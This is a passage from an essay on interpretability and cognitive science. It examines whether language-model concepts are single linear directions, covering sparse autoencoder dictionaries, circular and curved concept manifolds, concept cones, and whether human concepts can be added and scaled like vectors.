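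An essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that even a perfect list of features, with exact knowledge of when each is active, would leave out some of the activation space's structure. Related features in real dictionaries tend to point in similar directions, and this pattern would be lost if researchers rebuilt the space with the directions placed at random. The concept coordinate space omits this arrangement because it contains only z from the formula Az, and the directions are in A.

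Peng and colleagues think much of this clustering is another effect of compound entries. Directions for two places in San Francisco would be close together if both contained a "San Francisco" direction. Their evidence is that the median cosine between entries for inputs with particular opening letters fell from 0.144 in a Gemini dictionary of 32,768 entries to 0.008 in one of 131,072. Opening letters are a small family of concepts and may not be typical. The circular arrangement of the days of the week (see *Concepts that take up more than one direction*) is harder to explain this way.

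Even a fixed dictionary need not have one direction for each human concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a dictionary entry as the set of inputs that activate it. In one example, three entries respond to every tiger, and one of them also responds to cars. A human concept may therefore correspond to several entries acting together. For standard sparse autoencoders, they proved that a group of entries can pick out a concept exactly only if no input outside the concept is a weighted average of inputs inside it.

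### The part of the activation left over

All these comparisons concern only the part of the activation that a dictionary reconstructs. Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries left out about 11% of the variance, and Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet also left some out. In Leask and colleagues' series, the average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 entries to 1.14 with 98,304, but the last doubling lowered it only from 1.21 to 1.14. A long tail of rare concepts would produce this pattern, and so would a part of the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

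Dictionaries with more stable entries can also be less complete. When Gerasimov and colleagues used the original type of sparse autoencoder, which penalises total strength instead of fixing the number of active entries, 81% of the entries were stable and almost none were unstable. But this dictionary explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for their main one. Pooling the most stable entries from several runs avoided most of this loss. That builds a better dictionary, but it doesn't show that the pooled entries are the network's own set of concept directions.

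### The weak claim and the strong claim

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the weak claim that networks represent many concepts as linear directions from the strong claim that everything a network computes with is a linear direction. People often conflate the two. Smith considered the weak claim well supported and the strong one probably false, and later regretted not having been firmer about the strong one. A complete dictionary of directions would fully describe what the network does only if the strong claim were true.

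Peng and colleagues' postulate is close to the strong claim, since it covers the whole activation for every input. Their tests don't establish this, because the three predictions could also hold if sparse directions made up only most of each activation and the rest had some other form. And because no later layer takes an embedding as input, we can't tell from matching entries which directions a network computes with.

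When Leask and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in GPT-2 with their largest dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 98% of the predictive performance it loses when those activations are set to zero. The dictionary therefore preserves most of what the layer contributes. But setting a layer to zero severely damages the model, so the missing 2% could still matter a good deal.

Smith's main argument is that a system can act on knowledge without representing it in any one place. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program represents the choice, but no single variable needs to hold the reason for it. Similarly, a network could use many small circuits to follow the rule for how knights move, with no direction for the rule itself. People have a concept of that rule, so premise 1 would fail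 for it, even if the network had a definite list of directions for everything it represents explicitly.

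## Concepts that take up more than one direction

Some concepts that a network clearly represents don't have a single direction. Days of the week are the best-known case. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the seven days in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. This is a problem for premise 1 as most people read it, because a circle can't be laid out along a single direction.

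### How the circle was found

Engels and colleagues searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that take up more than one direction. A sparse autoencoder can't give its vectors negative strengths, so two vectors can only reach the wedge between them. Covering a circle therefore takes at least three vectors, and most points on it then need two of them at once. If the dictionary instead has seven vectors, one pointing at each day of the week, each day needs only one. Since training rewards sparsity, a circular concept should show up as a group of vectors in a small subspace.

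Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components. The days of the week and the months each formed a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component corresponded to intensity, and the radius of the circle changed with it, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

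A two-dimensional cloud of points could also come from two ordinary concepts, such as latitude and longitude, varying independently along two directions. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on both properties, and the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

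### Whether the models use it

A shape in a plot might have no effect on what a model does. Engels and colleagues tested this with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

In "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear", Engels et al. fitted a linear map from Mistral's and Llama's activations to points on a circle representing the days of the week. They then replaced the point for one day with the point for another and set the rest of that token's activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also moved the activation to positions that don't correspond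 to any day, at various distances from the centre, and Mistral's answer changed with the angle. Positions between days also seem to have meaning, since Mistral placed "very early on Monday" towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

The result doesn't depend on fitting the circle to these prompts. At layer 8, the plane from the layer-8 dictionary worked nearly as well as the fitted circle. It also changed the answers when applied at layer 6, where a circle fitted directly to the layer-8 activations had almost no effect.

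### One dimension inside two

If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0), then Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The angle alone locates any point on the circle, so the circle's *intrinsic dimension* is 1. But Monday and Thursday are not multiples of each other, so the days span a plane, which has dimension 2.

The average of Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre. This point is in the plane but not on the circle, so it doesn't represent any day. Its angle is 77 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a later layer that read only the angle might still treat it as a time in the middle of the week. The average of all seven days is (0, 0), which has no angle.

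A single direction can't replace the circle. Reading along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. The reading shows how far a day is from Monday but not whether it comes before or after. Any other direction also mixes days from the two halves of the circle.

Each day does have its own direction, though. The reading along Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the other six days. Premise 1 therefore holds for "Tuesday" but not for "day of the week". The seven directions fit into two dimensions without much interference, as long as a token rarely refers to two days at once.

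### Concept manifolds

The general notion is a *concept manifold*. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* defines a concept as a topological space, meaning a set of values with a notion of which are close to one another. For example, time is a line and position on the Earth is a sphere. If the one-to-one map from the concept to its representation is also continuous, then under mild conditions the representation has the same overall shape as the concept, so an interval becomes a curve and a circle becomes a loop.

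A linear embedding must preserve sums, so it can only map a line to another straight line through the origin, which spans one dimension. A continuous one-to-one map doesn't have to preserve sums, so it can bend the line. Suppose that a value t between 0 and 10 produces the activation (t, t²). The activations for 2 and 4 are (2, 4) and (4, 16), which add up to (6, 20), but the activation for 6 is (6, 36). The curve has one intrinsic dimension but spans two dimensions.

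Bending costs dimensions, but it makes more questions answerable by a linear probe. On a straight line, a probe's reading can only rise or fall steadily with t, so a threshold can detect "more than 5" but not "about 5". On the curve, the probe vector (10, −1) gives 10t − t², which is 25 at t = 5, 24 at 4 and 6, and 9 at 1 and 9. A threshold can now pick out the middle. In general, a manifold that spans d dimensions has the form

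φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where z is the concept's value, the u's are directions, and the f's are functions of z that a linear probe can read. Each further independent function adds a dimension to the span, while the intrinsic dimension stays the same.

The same work fitted such functions to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States. Five functions of the date roughly separated the decades. Thirty-two functions of location picked out many individual states, although location has only two intrinsic dimensions. Three of the location functions were much easier to predict than the rest, so most of the extra dimensions probably carry weak signals. Moving the activation along the fitted time curve changed the year the model gave for a song, film or book. The method assumes that a concept's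 value is independent of everything else in the text. This is doubtful for release dates because musical styles change over time, so some fitted functions may partly reflect style.

### Why sparse autoencoders break curves up

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) extend the linear representation hypothesis to curved concepts. In their model, an activation is a sum of a few points, one from the manifold of each active concept. The usual hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a half-line from the origin. The researchers call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

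An autoencoder *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of dictionary vectors, whose size is at most the dimension of the manifold's span, can reconstruct every point on it. It can fail by *shattering* the manifold, so that different vectors reconstruct different parts, or by *dilution*, where the sets of active vectors at different points overlap but no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

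Bhalla and colleagues first trained autoencoders on 128-dimensional artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four dictionary vectors could be active at once. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with many more, they were diluted.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as colour, temperature and the days, reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more vectors, and levelled off only when the number of vectors was well above the dimension of the manifold's span. Most of the autoencoders represented years with some vectors for the last digit, which came on every ten years, and others for the decade. Such a dictionary represents the concept across several entries,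 so no single entry would reveal it.

A dictionary can divide the same curve in many ways, which is one more reason why dictionaries differ between training runs. This may also help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few circles. Bhalla and colleagues could not regroup the vectors for colours, days and temperature using cosine similarity, but they could using statistics on which vectors were active together.

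### Dictionaries made of blocks

Another option is to change the autoencoder, as Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did in *Structuring Sparsity* by arranging dictionary vectors in small blocks that switch on or off together. Within an active block, each vector's strength can take any value, including a negative one. The length of the block's contribution shows how strongly the concept is present, and its position in the block's subspace shows which value the concept has. For the days of the week, these would be the radius and the angle.

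On artificial sums of manifolds, a block recovered 93–97% of the variance of its matching manifold, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. The data had exactly the structure the method assumes, so this mostly confirms that the method works as intended. The results on DINOv3, a network trained on images, are more informative. Blocks of two to four dimensions described its activations in fewer bits than single directions did. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, although nothing in the set-up required this.

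InceptionV1, an older image network, has a well-known family of neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of orientations. A single block stayed active for all orientations, so the separate detectors seem to each capture part of one manifold. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's activation goes once around a circle in one plane, twice around a circle in a second plane, and three times around a circle in a third. These planes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance, so capturing 89% of the variance takes six dimensions, even though a single angle describes the concept.

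Blocks can capture concepts compactly, but they aren't guaranteed to. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points to a gap between what blocks can represent and what they learn in training, and proposes using labelled objects to guide them.

### Subspaces that miss the origin

A more practical question is whether several dimensions help to control a model. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models. Five of the methods fit an *affine subspace*, which is the set of points b + Lq. Here b is the average activation for the concept, the columns of L are directions in which the concept varies, and q is a list of coordinates. For animals, b roughly represents "some animal" and q specifies which one. A linear subspace is the special case where b is zero.

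Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from each fitted shape and blended them into the model's activation while it followed unrelated instructions. A language model then scored the output from 0 to 2 on four things: whether it mentioned the concept, whether it was fluent, whether it followed the instruction, and how varied the examples of the concept were. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four. These are some of the results for Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, averaged over the concepts:

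| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Affine subspaces (five methods) | 1.54–1.59 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.39 |
| Single direction, from a difference of averages | 1.04 |
| Sparse-autoencoder vectors | 0.99 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 |
| Single direction, trained to steer | 0.68 |

The affine methods clearly score higher than single directions, but this isn't good evidence that concepts need many directions, because the affine methods also have an offset and the single directions don't. The affine scores changed little as the number of dimensions rose from 1 to 16, and fell when the offset was zero, so most of the gain in this model seems to come from the offset. In the other three models, random points around the average did much worse, so the directions matter there as well.

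Curvature made even less difference. A curve fitted through the averages for the seven days scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, just ahead of the best affine subspace at 1.84. In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve scored 1.71 and all five affine methods scored higher. In the larger models, asking for the concept in the prompt generally beat every method that edits activations.

### Concept cones

Other proposals still use directions but limit how they combine. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, define a *concept cone* as the set of all sums of some concept directions with non-negative weights. The cone of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the 45-degree wedge between them. It contains (3, 1), which is 2 × (1, 0) + (1, 1), but not (0, 1), which would need a weight of −1 on (1, 0). The span of the same two vectors allows negative weights, so it is the whole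 plane.

Sparse autoencoders learn cones, and so do concept bottleneck models, networks that must predict the strengths of human-labelled concepts before giving an answer. The strengths are non-negative in both. Rocchi and colleagues test a dictionary by checking whether a few of its vectors, with non-negative weights, add up to the direction for a human-labelled concept. This is harder to pass than a test of whether the direction lies in the dictionary's span, since the span is usually the whole activation space.

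A cone can also represent a single concept. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for cones built from up to five perpendicular directions that each control whether a model accepts a simple factual statement. Adding one of these directions should make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, and removing it should make the model answer "No" to a true one. In Qwen 7B and Gemma 9B, random directions from a five-dimensional cone flipped at least 97% of the answers. In Gemma 2B, the share fell from 100% with one or two dimensions to 27% with five.

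In all five models tested, one direction was enough to flip more than 98% of the answers. The larger cones show that this direction isn't unique, but not that truth needs five dimensions. A direction that only raises the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" would also pass the test, so some of these directions may not represent truth.

### Sums of regions

The *Minkowski sum* of two sets is the set of all sums of one point from each. For example, a horizontal segment of length 2 and a vertical segment of length 1 sum to a rectangle. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose as a working hypothesis that activations in the image network DINOv2 fill a shape of this kind. In their 32,000-entry dictionary for DINOv2's 768-dimensional activations, some groups of vectors were much more alike than chance would produce, some pairs pointed in opposite directions, and a few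 vectors that encoded position were active almost everywhere. The dictionary therefore did not look like a set of nearly perpendicular directions.

Under their hypothesis, each family of concepts is a polytope, as in the proposal for categories in *What a concept direction is*. Its corners are typical examples called *archetypes*. An activation is the sum of one point from each of a few polytopes, such as a point near "rabbit" among the animals, one near "brown" among the colours and one near "fluffy" among the textures. A concept corresponds to being close to a corner. Pushing an activation far enough in one direction takes it out of the region where activations are meaningful, which would explain why strong steering often stops working. The idea draws on a psychological theory of concepts as regions, discussed in *Whether human concepts can be added and scaled like vectors*.

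The longer 2025 version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* derives this shape from attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the result lies in the polytope whose corners are those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, and their total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' polytopes. The derivation is sound for the output of one attention step, but it doesn't give a fixed polytope for each family of concepts, because the vectors that a head averages change with every image and an activation also contains the results of other steps.

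Fel and Wang's team stress that the evidence is preliminary. Straight lines between the activations of two tokens quickly moved away from real activations, while paths through neighbouring real activations stayed close to them. A curved manifold such as the circle of days would give the same result. Ten archetypes per image also rebuilt the activations with less error than the dictionary did, but fitting one image at a time is probably easier than fitting all images with one dictionary.

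Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer generally aren't enough to identify the polytopes that produced them. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three segments and also of two triangles. The same activations could therefore come from three concepts with two extremes each or from two concepts with three extremes each. One proposal is to use attention weights and earlier layers to tell such cases apart.

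### Which linear claim survives

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis reply that a plane is as linear as a line, and Engels and colleagues agree. An early version of their work prompted discussion of what "linear" means. They now say that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* also treats manifolds as compatible with the hypothesis, and *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* describes affine subspaces as multidimensional generalisations of directions.

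A concept that takes up several directions still lies in a linear subspace, but so does any set of activations, since all of R^d is a linear subspace. The claim has content only if each concept's subspace is small and the subspaces of different concepts overlap little. Engels and colleagues state this stronger version, describing an activation as a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features, each in its own subspace and nearly perpendicular to the others.

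In this version, contributions from different concepts still add, and linear probes can still detect particular facts such as "it is Tuesday" or "the song is from the 1970s". But a concept's values no longer have to be multiples of one vector, and adding or scaling inside its subspace doesn't always give another meaningful value. Premise 1 would become the claim that each human concept has a low-dimensional subspace and a map into it. Step 4 of the counting argument is still false, and the number of concepts is an even poorer guide to the number of dimensions, since seven days can share a plane while the orientation of a curve takes up six dimensions or more.

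The evidence that curved concepts add together is weaker than the evidence that the curves exist. Bhalla and colleagues present the sum of manifolds as a model to reason with and don't claim that networks follow it, and the artificial tests used data constructed as such a sum. In their main intervention, Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle with its average. This shows that the circle is enough for the calculation, but not that it combines by addition with whatever else the token represents.

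## Whether human concepts can be added and scaled like vectors

Premise 2 of the counting argument equates concept space with the span of the concept directions. Any list of vectors has a span, so this space always exists in the network. But calling it a space of human concepts implies that people's concepts combine as vectors do, which may be false. Kim and colleagues assumed this when they gave humans a vector space, E_h, beside the machine's. We can always add and scale the lists of concept strengths that make up the concept coordinate space, but the results may not match anything people do with concepts.

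### Trying the rules on ordinary concepts

A vector space is a set whose members can be added together or multiplied by any real number, with the result always in the set. It contains a zero, which leaves any member unchanged when added to it, and each member has a negative that adds with it to zero. Members can be added in any order, and doubling a sum gives the same result as doubling each member and then adding.

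The zero vector is the easiest part of a vector space to interpret in terms of concepts. A list of zeros describes a text in which no concept is present, such as a blank page. The zero point is less clear for single concepts. Silence is a natural zero for loudness, but 0 °C is a convention, and the colour wheel has no natural zero.

Scaling a concept by a negative number is harder to interpret. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) describes a coding in which "bachelor" is plus for adult and human and minus for married. The negative of that vector represents something married, non-human and non-adult, but "not a bachelor" covers husbands, women and chairs, which no single vector describes.

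Linear algebra can also express "not" through orthogonal projection, a method mentioned in *Should Semantic Vector Composition be Explicit?* (Widdows, Howell and Cohen, 2021), a survey of ways to combine word vectors. Suppose the first coordinate is redness and the second is roundness, so that a tomato is (3, 4) and a lime is (0, 4). Projecting out redness turns both into (0, 4). Adding "minus red", (−1, 0), turns the tomato into (2, 4), which is still red, and the lime into (−1, 4), which is less red than something with no red in it. So "not red" works as a projection, but not as a vector we can add.

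Scaling makes sense for concepts that come in degrees, such as anger or loudness. "Twice a cat" has no settled meaning, since it could be two cats, a more typical cat, or greater confidence that the animal is a cat. Work on word vectors often avoids the problem by measuring similarity with the cosine, which, as Widdows and colleagues note, deliberately ignores length, so "cat" and "twice cat" count as the same. But length still affects the direction of a sum, so if the lengths are arbitrary, that direction is too. For example, if cat is (1, 0) and dog is (0, 1), cat plus dog points 45 degrees away from cat, while twice cat plus dog points 27 degrees away.

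The usual example against adding concepts is "pet fish". A guppy is a typical pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish. Addition explains part of this. Suppose a vector's three coordinates represent being kept at home, living in water and being brightly coloured. If the typical pet is (1, 0, 0) and the typical fish is (0, 1, 0), their sum is (1, 1, 0), which matches neither. But a guppy is (1, 1, 1), and every weighted sum of the two vectors has 0 in the third place. People know that pet fish are colourful because they have seen some, or because they can guess why anyone would keep one. A network could store this fact by giving "pet fish" its own vector, but that would be a third concept, not the sum of the other two.

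Another option is to treat some concepts as operations. Widdows and colleagues describe a model by Baroni and Zamparelli (2010) that represents nouns as vectors and adjectives as matrices, so that an adjective transforms the noun it describes. In this model, "Roman" is a matrix and "Rome" is a vector, so the two can't be compared directly, although people find them obviously related.

### Vectors whose sums mean nothing

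The mind could still store concepts as vectors. A ten-digit phone number is a point in R^10, but adding two phone numbers doesn't give a useful phone number. The *encoding claim* is that a list of numbers represents each concept. E_h requires the *arithmetic claim*, that adding and scaling these lists corresponds to combining and strengthening the concepts.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024) that a concept is fundamentally a point in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. Their examples include "accordion", "seven", "that" and the things you would take from your home in a fire. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether concepts are prototypes, definitions, relations or parts of larger theories, and Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can accommodate all of these theories. For example, people agree faster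 that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and vectors can capture this if the robin's vector is closer than the goose's to the vector for "bird". The researchers explain our ability to define a word or form a category on the spot by proposing that phrases and whole sentences can have vectors in the same space as words.

They don't think that a vector has a meaning by itself. It gets its meaning from its distances and angles to other vectors and from what a larger computation does with it. They illustrate this with fractions, which a computer can store as pairs of whole numbers. The program adds two pairs by the rule

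(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd).

For a half and a third, written as (1, 2) and (1, 3), the rule for adding fractions gives (5, 6), which is correct. Adding the pairs as vectors gives (2, 5), or two fifths, which is wrong. Doubling (1, 2) as a vector gives (2, 4), which is still one half. So pairs of numbers can represent fractions even though adding and scaling the pairs as vectors doesn't add and scale the fractions.

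The work by Piantadosi and colleagues supports the claim that vectors can encode human concepts, but leaves open whether those concepts can be added and scaled like vectors. They discuss vector arithmetic, including analogies like the one between "king" and "queen", but acknowledge that other geometric comparisons capture human analogies better. They also suggest that people project a shared concept vector differently for each task, "perhaps nonlinearly".

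Even the encoding claim is partly about what is possible. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that very simple systems, such as grids of cells that blink on and off, can also simulate any computation, so vectors aren't unique in being able to represent every kind of concept. They prefer vectors because vectors handle degrees of similarity and plausibly resemble neural activity, though they say it isn't clear what in the brain the individual numbers would correspond to.

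### Concepts as regions

In the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of *conceptual spaces*, a concept is a region, not a vector. The axes of the space are *quality dimensions*, such as hue, brightness, temperature or pitch. In theories of this kind, each object is a point, and objects that are closer together are more similar (Hernández Conde, *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*). Some dimensions always occur together, as pitch and loudness do in a tone, and Gärdenfors calls such a group a *domain*. A property like "red" is a region in one domain, while a concept like "apple" combines regions from several, with weights for their importance and information about how they go together.

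*Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces* quotes Gärdenfors's 1990 proposal that a natural property must be a *convex* region, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. Suppose "lukewarm" covers water from 30 to 40 °C. The average of 32 and 38 is 35, which is lukewarm, but their sum is 70, which is scalding. A convex region contains the averages of its points but usually not their sums or multiples. By contrast, we can follow a concept direction as far as we like and it still counts as the same concept.

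The two pictures are closer when it comes to reading a concept. One way to divide a space into convex regions is to give each concept a prototype and assign every point to the nearest one. The squared distance from a point x to a prototype p is

|x|² − 2(x · p) + |p|².

The first term is the same for every prototype, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest value of x · p − |p|²/2. This score is an inner product plus a constant, like a linear probe with a bias. With prototypes at 10, 35 and 60 degrees for cold, lukewarm and hot, water at 30 degrees scores 250, 437.5 and 0, so it is lukewarm. A network could therefore identify which of Gärdenfors's regions a point is in by comparing these scores, even though adding two points in a region has no meaning. In this respect conceptual spaces resemble the concept manifolds described in *Concepts that take up more than one direction*.

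The number of concepts also has little to do with the number of dimensions in this theory. The three dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness have room for any number of colour words. This is a reason to doubt that a human concept space needs an axis for each concept, as the concept coordinate space has by definition. *How many dimensions human concepts need* discusses attempts to estimate the number from people's judgments.

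The theory of convexity covers more than the evidence for it. Most supporting arguments come from single domains such as colour, according to *Criteria of naturalness in conceptual spaces*. Hernández Conde argues against requiring convexity.

*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) uses "conceptual space" to mean the span of basis vectors that stand for the distinctions an agent can make. This is close to premise 2, but it is a definition, not a finding about people, and Amornbunchornvej says the results don't describe human cognition. In this model, the agent adds a dimension only when its experiences differ enough from anything in the current span. Suppose the span is the first axis of R^3 and the agent experiences (1, 2, 0). The part outside the span is (0, 2, 0), which has a squared length of 4. If the squared lengths must total more than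 10 to justify a new dimension, one such experience isn't enough, but three are, because they total 12. A weighted sum of old concepts never needs a new dimension, so "pet fish" would need one only because of the colour.

### When similarity depends on the order

Representing concepts as points or regions suggests that similarity is a kind of distance. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and an inner product is symmetric too. But Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) showed that people's similarity judgments are often asymmetric.

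Tversky used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. Of 69 people, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 people rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. A similar asymmetry appeared in an experiment with letters flashed briefly on a screen. People mistook a letter for a standard that contained it (such as F for E) 17.1% of the time, but mistook the larger letter for the smaller standard 12.4% of the time. Researchers had usually explained such differences by a bias towards certain answers. Tversky tried to rule this out by asking people only whether the two letters were the same.

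Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of distances. The similarity of a to b is

θ f(shared) − α f(only in a) − β f(only in b),

where f measures the importance of a set of features and θ, α and β are weights. People focus on the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β. Suppose someone knows four things about North Korea and ten about China, three of them shared, and that each counts 1. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.8. In the other direction it is 3 − 3.5 − 0.1 = −0.6.

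One geometric reply keeps the linear algebra but treats similarity as a process with steps. *A quantum geometric model of similarity* uses the mathematics of quantum probability, in which the order of two questions can change the answer. The model describes the form of the judgments and doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. In a simplified version, each country is a subspace, with more dimensions if people know more about it. For example, North Korea could be the line through (0.8, 0, 0.6) and China the plane of the first two axes. The initial state of mind, (0.45, 0.60, 0.66), is about equally close to both. Projecting it onto North Korea and then China leaves a vector with squared length 0.37, while the reverse order leaves 0.13. The squared length measures similarity, so North Korea is more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

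Neural networks can also produce asymmetry because a concept's probe vector can differ from its representation vector. Suppose cat and happy keep their earlier representation vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), but have the probe vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cat probe responds to "happy" with 1, and the happy probe responds to "cat" with 0. Asymmetric judgments are therefore a problem for the simpler idea that each human concept is one point and similarity is the distance between points, but they don't rule out the encoding claim. Tversky considered symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts.

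### Who bit whom

The most serious problem for the arithmetic claim is that adding concepts doesn't capture how they relate to each other. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" involve the same three concepts at the same strengths, and are therefore the same point in the concept coordinate space, whatever network we use. People easily tell the two apart, so the coordinate space is missing something that human thought has.

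In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against *connectionism*, which explains the mind as a network of simple units. They argued that thought is *systematic*: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned a language from a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, but native speakers never do. The two thoughts, they say, consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as sentences do, but a set of active features has no arrangement.

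A network could use separate features for "dog as agent" and "dog as acted on". This distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", but not "dog bites man and cat chases mouse" from "dog chases mouse and cat bites man". Both of the longer sentences have dog and cat as agents, man and mouse as acted on, and biting and chasing as actions. Adding features such as "dog as biter of a man" solves this, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that the number of basic features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. The features "dog as agent" and "dog as acted on" would also be unrelated, so nothing would explain why a person who can think of a dog in one role can think of it in the other.

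Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a system of structured symbols. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for connectionists, who either can't explain systematicity or explain it by building the kind of symbol system they wanted to replace. The dilemma matters for theories of the mind but less for the embedding question, because a network that implements structured symbols still represents them in its activations.

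### Multiplying instead of adding

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn and shows how vectors can represent symbolic structures such as sentences. Each word in a sentence is a *filler*, each position is a *role*, and both have vectors. The *tensor product* binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The sentence's representation is the sum of these products.

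Let dog be (1, 2) and man be (3, 1). Let the role of agent be (1, 1) and the role of patient, the one acted on, be (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. To combine a word with a role, we multiply the word's first entry by each entry of the role, then do the same with the word's second entry. Dog as agent is then (1, 1, 2, 2), and man as patient is (3, −3, 1, −1).

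| | Dog bites man | Man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two words | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Sum of the tensor products | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

We can also recover the words from (4, −2, 3, 1). To find the agent, we take the inner product of each pair of entries with the agent's role vector, (1, 1), and divide by 2, its squared length. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is the vector for dog. Recovery is exact here because the role vectors are at right angles. "Dog as agent" and "dog as patient" share the same dog vector, unlike Fodor and Pylyshyn's unrelated features.

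Tensor products need many dimensions. Combining a filler space of 1,000 dimensions with a role space of 10 gives 10,000 dimensions, more than the 4,096 in a layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Each further level of nested roles multiplies the total by 10 again, so a second level, as in "the cat that chased the mouse", would take 100,000. Widdows and colleagues calculate that in one well-known scheme, which gives words different tensors according to their grammar, a relative pronoun like "that" would need 8.1 billion numbers if nouns and sentences had 300 dimensions each.

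To represent structure, the concept coordinate space needs an axis for each pair of a concept and a role, so a million concepts and ten roles make ten million axes. But a network needs far fewer extra dimensions if it can store the pairs in superposition. Only a few pairs are active in any sentence, and in Garg and colleagues' argument, the number of dimensions that suffices for linear reading is proportional to the logarithm of the number of concepts. Going from a million to ten million raises that logarithm by about a sixth, from 13.8 to 16.1. This assumes that every pair gets its own nearly perpendicular direction, which a real network might not provide.

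Piantadosi and colleagues describe *vector symbolic architectures*, which can bind two vectors without adding dimensions by multiplying them entry by entry. To store where two presidents were born, we multiply the vector for Virginia by Washington's and the vector for Texas by Lyndon Johnson's, then add the results. Dividing by Johnson's vector gives Texas plus noise. The noise is harmless if the vectors are random and therefore nearly perpendicular. But random vectors don't put similar concepts close together, and Piantadosi and colleagues list this conflict between binding and similarity as an open problem. Entry-by-entry multiplication also gives the same result in either order, so Widdows and colleagues describe shuffling the entries of one vector first.

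### Binding in language models

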